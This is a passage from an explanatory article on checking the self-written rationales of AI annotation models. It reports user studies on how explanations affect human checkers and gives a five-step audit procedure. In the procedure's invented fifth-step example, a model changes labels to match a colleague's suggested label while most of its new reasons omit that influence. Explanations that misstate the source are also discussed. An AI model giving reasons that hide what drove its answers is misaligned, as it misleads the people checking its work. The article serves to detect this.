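| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the first two rows, which measures how well people distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones, is 37 to 39 points in every group. The group with verdict explanations accepted slightly more verdicts, both correct and wrong. This would be expected if the explanations were merely persuasive, but the difference may be due to chance.

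People who saw no explanation were much more likely to open all the evidence, but their decisions weren't noticeably better in this study. The explanations may have been good summaries that saved people some reading. However, the researchers had lightly edited them for quality, while an annotation system would show its explanations unedited. If an explanation leaves out or misstates something in the evidence, a person who hasn't opened the evidence is unlikely to notice. People who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence, although both correlations were weak.

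Some participants did use the explanations to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others noticed that an explanation didn't match the evidence. GPT-4o's explanation of "clothes is" would help a teacher in the same way. In both cases, the person can compare the explanation with the label or the source.

By contrast, the people in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which explanations led people to accept wrong advice more often. This didn't happen in their own study, and they think easy access to the evidence may be why. In previous work that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them, but all except three of their 208 participants opened at least some of the evidence.

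Whether a reason helps a checker therefore seems to depend on what else the checker reads. A reason alone mostly makes a label easier to accept. If the checker also has the source text and the guidelines, the reason can help them find a mistake, but they may also rely on it and skip the source. None of these studies tested professional annotators who check hundreds of labels a day. Such annotators may skip the source more often than volunteers who check eight claims.

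### Checking a sample of rationales

Anyone who uses a self-rationalizing annotator can measure how useful its reasons are on a small sample. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Draw a random sample**, for example 200 items. Rare labels may need an extra sample, with separate counts.
2. **Label each item from the source and the guidelines alone.** The checker reads the model's label and reason only afterwards, so that they can't influence the checker's own decision.
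3. **Compare the labels.** If they differ, the checker rereads the guidelines, and a second person decides the difficult cases.
4. **Judge the reason separately from the label.** Does it describe the source correctly? Does it support the label that the model gave, according to the guidelines?
5. **Change something irrelevant and run the model again.** The change could be a different order of labels or a note that a colleague chose a certain label. Running the unchanged prompt twice as well shows how many labels change by chance.

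Here is an invented result for the first four steps:

| Reason | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and supports the label | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Accurate but supports another label | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Misstates the source | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The annotator labels 85% of the items correctly. If people rechecked only the 35 items with a faulty reason, they would find 15 of the 30 wrong labels. That is efficient, since 43% of those items have wrong labels, compared with 15% of the whole sample. But they would miss the other 15 wrong labels, which make up 9% of the items whose reasons have no visible fault.

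For the fifth step, suppose the checker runs 100 of the items again. 3 labels change when the prompt is unchanged. When the prompt includes a note that a colleague chose a different label, 18 labels change to the colleague's choice, but only 5 of the 18 new reasons mention the colleague. Since about 3 labels would probably have changed anyway, the note probably caused about 15 of the 18 changes. The simplest remedy is to keep such notes out of the prompt. If the model needs them, people should check the affected labels without relying on the reasons.

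A team can also test whether the reasons help its checkers by giving half of them the labels with reasons and the other half the same labels without. It would then count how many of the known wrong labels each half catches and how many correct labels each half rejects. With only 30 wrong labels, a difference of two or three means very little, so the team should combine the counts from several rounds. If the checkers with reasons keep catching fewer mistakes, the team can hide the reasons until after each checker has decided.
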